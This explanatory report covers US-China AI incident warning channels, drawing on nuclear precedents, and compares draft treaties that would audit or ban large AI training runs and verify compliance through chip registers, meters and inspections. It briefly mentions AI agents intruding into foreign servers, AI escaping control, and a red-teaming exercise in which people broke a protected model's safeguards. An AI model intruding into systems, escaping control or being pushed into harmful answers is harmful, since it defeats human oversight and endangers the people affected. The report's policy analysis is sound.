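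Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, after the Chernobyl reactor exploded that April. The Soviet government had said nothing publicly for more than two days, until after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. The convention requires a state to immediately notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, if an accident could send radiation across a border in amounts that matter for safety. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and keep supplying information. Each member also names a contact point that is available around the clock.

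Japan informed the IAEA on the first day of the Fukushima accident in 2011. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that probably came from the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no country has admitted to being the source. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so a government could argue that it had no duty to notify anyone.

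| | 1963 hotline | 1986 convention | US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to use it | In an emergency, as either leader judges | When an accident could send significant radiation across a border | For a "serious" incident, not defined publicly |
| Duty to warn | No | Yes | Not stated publicly |
| Who receives the warning | The other leader | Affected states, directly or through the IAEA | Not stated publicly |
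| What must follow | Nothing | More information, and answers to affected states' questions | Not stated publicly |
| Use | Several crises, starting in 1967 | Japan reported Fukushima; nobody reported the 2017 release | No publicly known use |

The United States and China both belong to the 1986 convention, so each has already accepted a duty to report its nuclear accidents to other countries. The convention's trigger would be difficult to copy for AI, because neighbouring countries can measure radiation, as Sweden did after the Chernobyl accident, but a country may never notice that a foreign AI agent has been inside its servers.

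The hotline is easier to copy, but it works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries already had a telephone link.

### Why both governments resist limits

Trump mainly argues that regulation would hold back American companies and help China. At the Shenzhen summit he said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good" (News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)). He had told Fox News in May that it is hard to agree on guardrails with a country "when we are competing with each other". Bessent also argues that American labs must keep their lead for security reasons. He says it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese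 models, which he says attackers are already using.

These are reasons for the United States not to accept limits alone. They are much weaker reasons to refuse a limit that binds both countries, since an equal limit would slow China too and might preserve the American lead. The United States could still reasonably refuse if it had no way to tell whether China was complying.

China has not rejected limits so bluntly. Xi says AI must always remain under human control, but he has not publicly proposed a limit on how powerful a model may be. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China opposed using technological monopolies and coercive measures to hold back other countries' AI. It also wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, with rules based on broad consensus. China founded WAICO to give developing countries more access to AI.

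If the United States is ahead, as Trump and Bessent say, a limit agreed now could keep China behind. The Soviet government objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States defines by itself. An agreement would probably have to offer China something in return, and China's obvious request would be looser chip controls.

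### Whether a narrow channel can grow

Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, thinks a sweeping US-China framework is unrealistic and wants to begin where both countries clearly face the same risk. Officials could agree on terminology, compare methods for testing models and rehearse their response to an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, similarly suggests starting by sharing non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even this.

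The reasoning is plausible because the two governments would have to settle practical questions to make a channel work. They would need common incident classes to agree on when to send a warning. To judge how serious an incident is, their experts would need some shared understanding of what models can do. Each accurate warning would also give the recipient some reason to believe the next one.

The Cold War supports this hope only partly. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement, but fear after the Cuban missile crisis probably led to both. They did not agree until 1971 to tell each other immediately about any accident that might involve a nuclear detonation. If the AI channel developed at the same pace, the United States and China would not agree to a similar duty to warn until 2034.

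One objection to going further is that the talks could help the rival. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network would also teach the recipient how to do it, and advice on testing for hacking ability could help a developer improve that ability. This is a good reason to restrict what the two sides share, but a basic warning, such as "One of our companies' agents may be in your power grid, and we are shutting it down", reveals very little.

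Cai worries instead that global AI governance could become a closed club of a few technological powers. The channel would not have helped Australia in the Medicare case, because Australia is not part of it. The 1986 convention, by contrast, requires a government to warn every country that might be affected. The United States and China could later open their channel to others, which would be easier if they chose definitions that other countries could use.

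The talks could also give both governments an excuse to do nothing else. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and says this "can't wait until 2027". A warning line would not slow development, and a president who opposes regulation can point to it as evidence that he is managing the danger. This suspicion is reasonable, because Trump announced guardrails without any content a day after he rejected global regulation. But the United States had no binding federal rules for frontier models before the dialogue began, so it is hard to argue that the talks have replaced any.

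The channel could create pressure for such a rule. To warn China within hours, the US government would have to hear from its own companies within hours, and a voluntary system cannot guarantee that.

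## Treaties to limit frontier AI and how compliance would be checked

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but both governments resist limits on what their companies build. Researchers have drafted treaties with such limits anyway, so that a text is ready in case the governments change their minds. Of two proposals from 2025, one would let developers train very large models if auditors were satisfied with their safety, while the other would ban such training everywhere, possibly for decades.

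### Audits or a ban

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Governments' AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test any model above it at intervals during its development, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause, much like suspending a licence in the middle of training. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

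Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, think no audit could make such a model safe enough, because nobody knows how to control artificial superintelligence (AI much better than people at every mental task). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Trager and colleagues would only have required a licence. The hypothetical California company's run would be 200 times the limit.

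To train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and either country's inspectors could refuse. This is a single international licence, which no government has agreed to for AI. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025, but nobody could add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to an old model.

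The draft would also require anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to keep them in a declared and monitored building, though they would still own them. It would ban research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training methods that avoid large data centres, and on better AI chips. Work on a particular use, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

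| | Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Ban on large training runs (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Compute threshold that the institutes set and revise; no figure proposed | Approval above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴; chip clusters above 16 H100s |
| Duty | Audits of models, security and management; pause if the risk is unacceptable; cloud companies identify customers and report their use | Stop larger runs; move chip clusters to monitored sites; stop restricted research |
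| Inspector | Safety institutes or other public bodies for models; private firms for security and management; perhaps an international body for sites | American and Chinese inspectors, and a technical body under a council of the two countries |
| Sanction | The state must pause the model; no penalty for a state that refuses | More monitoring, loss of chips, economic sanctions; sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |
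| Exit | No clause | 12 months' notice; the state must give up or disable its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |

The conditional treaty requires less of governments, but it depends on tests that do not exist yet. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. The institutes would therefore often have to decide on weak evidence whether to halt a project worth billions of dollars. The proposal also does not specify what happens if the American institute approves a model and the British one does not. China has no official national institute, though five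 Chinese organisations together do similar work.

A ban is easier to apply, because inspectors only have to count operations, not judge whether the model is dangerous. But it would be hard to enforce against the United States and China, the two countries that would run it. They are the council's only initial members, and it acts by consensus, so either could block a finding that it had broken the rules. The council must also approve every challenge inspection, so either country could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an accused state has no right to refuse such an inspection.

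Scher and colleagues rely instead on inspectors stationed at the declared sites, on each country's intelligence services, and on what the draft calls Protective Actions. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would defend themselves this way with or without a treaty, and that written conditions would deter cheats and limit abuse. The conditions might restrain a strike on a small country, but if one nuclear power bombed another's data centre because of a mistaken intelligence report, the treaty would have made war more likely.

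### How a limit should end

Scher and colleagues set no date for lifting the ban but suggest waiting for several conditions, including years of success at alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks governments are more likely to sign if they can see a way out of the agreement. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveys defines what success would end the treaty. They mostly set a time limit or specify how a dissatisfied member can leave.

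Finke compares several conditions for raising a compute limit, and all of them have faults. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it isn't tied to the level of danger, and developers could spend the last year preparing to restart. Governments could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident, and good behaviour by weaker models is poor evidence of how stronger ones will behave. A council of experts could decide, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter.

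A technical test for when to relax a treaty's limit is also hard to design. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers. None of them succeeded on all ten test cases. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had used the first result as its condition would have relaxed the limit too early.

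Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could respond in time if an outsider started to catch up.

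An extension needs agreement, however, so the government most eager to resume could reject every proposed condition and wait for the treaty to lapse. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead favours the more cautious of the two countries. The council can amend it only by consensus, so that country could keep the ban in place indefinitely. The other could leave only by giving up its chips, which a government that had decided to race would be very unlikely to do voluntarily. Taking the chips by force would again mean attacking a nuclear power. It is easier to imagine governments signing Finke's version, provided that they use the five years to agree on what counts as safe.

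### How long a training run takes

Both treaties count computation, so their inspectors need to know how many chips a forbidden run requires. The time is

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

An H100 chip can do at most 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at the usual 16-bit precision. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they average 40% of that rate, or about 4×10¹⁴ FLOP a second. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take about 29 days on 100,000 chips and about 79 years on 100.

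Inspectors can therefore ignore very small groups of chips if the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP makes their work much harder, because sixteen chips, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, would reach it in about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, because they assume that developers use less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's speed, and use more of its capacity.

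Counting the operations in one training run also misses some ways of making a model stronger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can give an existing model further training, transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, enlarge a model after training it, or let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. The draft ban limits the first with its separate threshold for existing models. The last involves no training, so a limit on training does not affect it.

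### Finding the chips

Inspectors must first find the chips. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, while 16 use about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. Satellites can detect the buildings, power lines and waste heat of the larger site. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

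Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The "currently deployable" methods include physical inspections and rough monitoring of electricity use. However, inspectors cannot tell AI training from climate modelling by electricity use alone, and nobody has published an estimate of how often this monitoring would raise a false alarm.

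Authorities inside a country have better tools, since they can require owners to report their chips, compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records, and search suspicious buildings. Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to find every cluster above 16 chips and move it to a monitored site. But their own timetable for the search has governments registering clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, clusters of 100 after about 100 days, and clusters of 16 only in the second year. Members on that timetable would miss the 120-day deadline, and it would be months before anyone could tell whether they were cheating or just slow.

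Smuggled chips are a larger gap. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month if they were all in one place. Satellites might find that site, since it would need as much electricity as any other large data centre. But an American inspector could not confirm that China had declared all its chips without knowing how many it had, and the estimate spans a tenfold range.

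### Registering them

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need a register of where each one is, much as the IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material. Ansari considers such a register feasible in the near term. New chips are easier to register. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, so inspectors could record serial numbers before the chips left the factory. Customs data can already show some suspicious trade routes.

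Under the ban, governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving a chip. They would have to treat broken chips as working until inspectors saw them destroyed, so that an owner couldn't report a chip as scrap, repair it and use it in secret.

A chip could also help to verify its own location. A trusted server sends it a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the location further. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a few dozen servers could provide such a service for less than $1 million over several years. It would work well for owners who want to show that they have not resold their chips, but owners with something to hide can leave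 a chip disconnected, so that the server has no reply from which to estimate its location.

### Finding out what they are used for

A data centre that runs a chatbot for millions of users can contain the same chips as one that trains the next model. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected. According to Ansari, software trained on such records has identified AI training with 95% accuracy under cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested the software against a developer that disguises training as something else, and it becomes less accurate when a developer divides a training run between several cloud companies.

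The most reliable method available now is to station inspectors at data centres. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous access to declared sites, supported by cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. American nuclear power stations already have resident government inspectors. AI companies would object more strongly than nuclear operators, and armed forces would not want foreign inspectors near their computers. Their draft agreement allows less physical access at sensitive sites, which are also where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

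Several proposals would replace some of the inspectors with technology.

One way to check compliance is to put a meter on each chip that counts operations and stops the chip when the owner has used up its allowance. The H100 already has counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. One proposed design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, with about 40,000 transistors in each circuit. Together they would use only about 0.5% as many transistors as the 80 billion in an H100. No working prototype of a secure meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the world's chips had a meter.

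Developers could also prove what they trained. During the run, they would save copies of the model at regular intervals and send inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, so that they could not later change the copies undetected. The inspectors would then repeat randomly chosen segments of the run on a computer that both sides trust. If ten of 1,000 recorded segments were false, repeating 100 would catch at least one of the ten about 65% of the time, and repeating 300 would do so about 97% of the time. But repeating 300 segments would take 30% as much computing as the original run, and the method only covers runs that the developer has declared. Ansari classes it as still needing research.

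A third idea is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so slow connections would allow people to use existing models but not train new ones. The limit may not work for long. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, using computers on different continents. These models are small by frontier standards, but the method is improving quickly.

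Governments could also design chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews a digital licence. If both the United States and China had to approve each renewal, neither could leave a treaty and keep its computing power. The hardware still needs development, but Ansari thinks the main objection is political, because many states would not accept a foreign power being able to shut down their computers.

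In Ansari's ratings, the methods ready for use generally either work best when owners cooperate or require people on site. Methods that would let rivals check compliance without having to trust each other are the least developed. Ansari also warns that the time to develop them is limited, because monitoring new chips is practical only while so few factories can make them.

### Looking for hidden sites

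A government that wanted to cheat would keep its project out of the declared data centres, so registers and meters would not help to find it. Scher and colleagues propose that governments look for unexplained electricity use, including at places such as aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power and could conceal a data centre. Governments would also interview AI researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred of them are essential to frontier development. If many of those people left public research at once, foreign intelligence services would probably notice.

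Whistleblowers might be the most useful source of information, since even a secret project needs electricians and engineers. The draft would protect them from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum, but this would do little for a Chinese engineer who could not leave the country.

Challenge inspections are the formal way to follow up a suspicion. The country would have to let inspectors into the site within 24 hours, and they could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. These terms are demanding, but they apply only after the council decides to inspect, and the United States or China could block that decision if it were the suspected country.

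A government could cheat without training a model, by using existing models to find better training methods in data centres that inspectors had approved for ordinary use. Scher and colleagues admit that this is much harder to check than training. In August 2025 they thought models were not obviously good enough for it to matter much, but that judgement is now out of date. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. The exact figure is doubtful because the company's own models made the ratings. Even so, a treaty negotiated today would have to cover what existing models do as well as how companies train new ones.

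### When the same model needs less computation

The biggest weakness of a fixed compute limit is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 3.7×10²⁴ in three years, 27 times less.

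| Chips | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for an equally capable model three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 26 hours |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 11 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 3.5 months |
| 100 | 79 years | 3 years |
| 16 | 495 years | 18 years |

Today a government would need about 100,000 chips to train such a model in a month. In three years it would need about 3,700, fewer than the 10,000 that intelligence services can probably find, and in five years about 400.

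The new chips might also come too late. Ansari cites an estimate that meters would take at least five and a half years to develop and install. By then, training the same model would take about 2.4×10²³ FLOP, which a hundred chips without meters could perform in about ten weeks.

The treaty body could lower the limit each year. In an emergency, the draft ban would let its director-general lower the limit immediately for 30 days before the council had to agree. But a lower limit would require finding smaller clusters and monitoring more people. Scher and colleagues worry that ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

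This is their reason for restricting research. The threefold fall comes from researchers' work, so it should slow if that work stops. Threefold is also only an average, and a single advance can have a larger effect. The transformer design behind today's language models cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, and another such advance could suddenly make a limit useless. The conditional treaty has no research ban, so its institutes would have to keep revising their threshold, and like the proposed IAIO, they might not hear of new methods in time.

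A research ban would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, since one person can start developing a new training method without special equipment. It would also restrict speech, because the draft forbids teaching or publishing prohibited research. The closest precedent is an American law that makes some nuclear information secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Courts have never settled whether that law is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech, because the government dropped the main case in 1979.

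### Slowing down or stopping

Supporters of limits disagree about how far to go. Some want companies and governments to slow, or "pace", frontier AI development (the term is in the title of a 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*). According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would prefer a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

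*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators would do some of the resident inspectors' work in the draft ban, and companies can admit them without waiting for a treaty. But a company can also ask them to leave, and their presence alone does not slow AI development. The second step is harder because companies face the same dilemma as the two states choosing between strict and lax rules.

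Others want a prohibition. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to show what such a ban would involve. Their main argument is that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, whereas nuclear regulators act on risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

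The 10% is a guess, and experts disagree widely. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. The decision also depends on how much a treaty would reduce the risk. Cutting a 10% risk to 1% would justify very large sacrifices, but a treaty could increase the danger if careful countries obeyed it while a careless one continued in secret.

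### The case against limits

Opponents fear losing the benefits of better AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models, and that the treaty would exempt safe projects such as medical tools, even above the limit. This answers only part of the objection, because the ban is meant to prevent general-purpose models that are much better at science, and such a model might help with many diseases that nobody had thought to build a special tool for. Scher and colleagues accept this loss and say that avoiding the danger is worth it.

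Others worry about who would be in charge. The United States and China would make up the council, and could amend the treaty for every member by agreeing between themselves. Other governments could make suggestions, but would have no vote unless the two let them join the council. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people at a private company might end up controlling a superintelligence. Even if they are right, that does not explain why India or Brazil should accept rules that two rivals can change without their consent. Adding seats to the council would be fairer, but would also give more countries a veto.

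The fear of cheating matters most in Washington. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up that lead. If China cheated successfully, the United States would have stopped its own companies for nothing. Supporters reply that each method of detection only has to catch part of what the others miss, and that a project large enough to matter would be hard to hide. The arithmetic supports their argument for now, but the argument would weaken each year if training kept getting cheaper, which is also why they want an agreement soon.

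The hardest objection to answer is that enforcement would be intrusive. The ban would require foreign inspectors in private data centres, monitoring of where scientists work, and punishment for some kinds of research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal limits and oversight by several countries. Those safeguards would probably work better in countries with independent courts than in China, where the police could use a list of monitored researchers to control them. The conditional treaty would be much less intrusive, because it leaves research alone and focuses on a few large developers.

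Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the full ban soon, and describe a gradual route to it. In the first stage, the two countries would pledge not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on each other's critical infrastructure. Later they would set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and data centres, and tell each other before starting a very large training run. The incident channel the two countries announced in September 2026 resembles one of these measures. Advance notice of training runs would be a useful next step. It would not limit either country, and each could use satellites to check the stated locations of the other's largest data centres.
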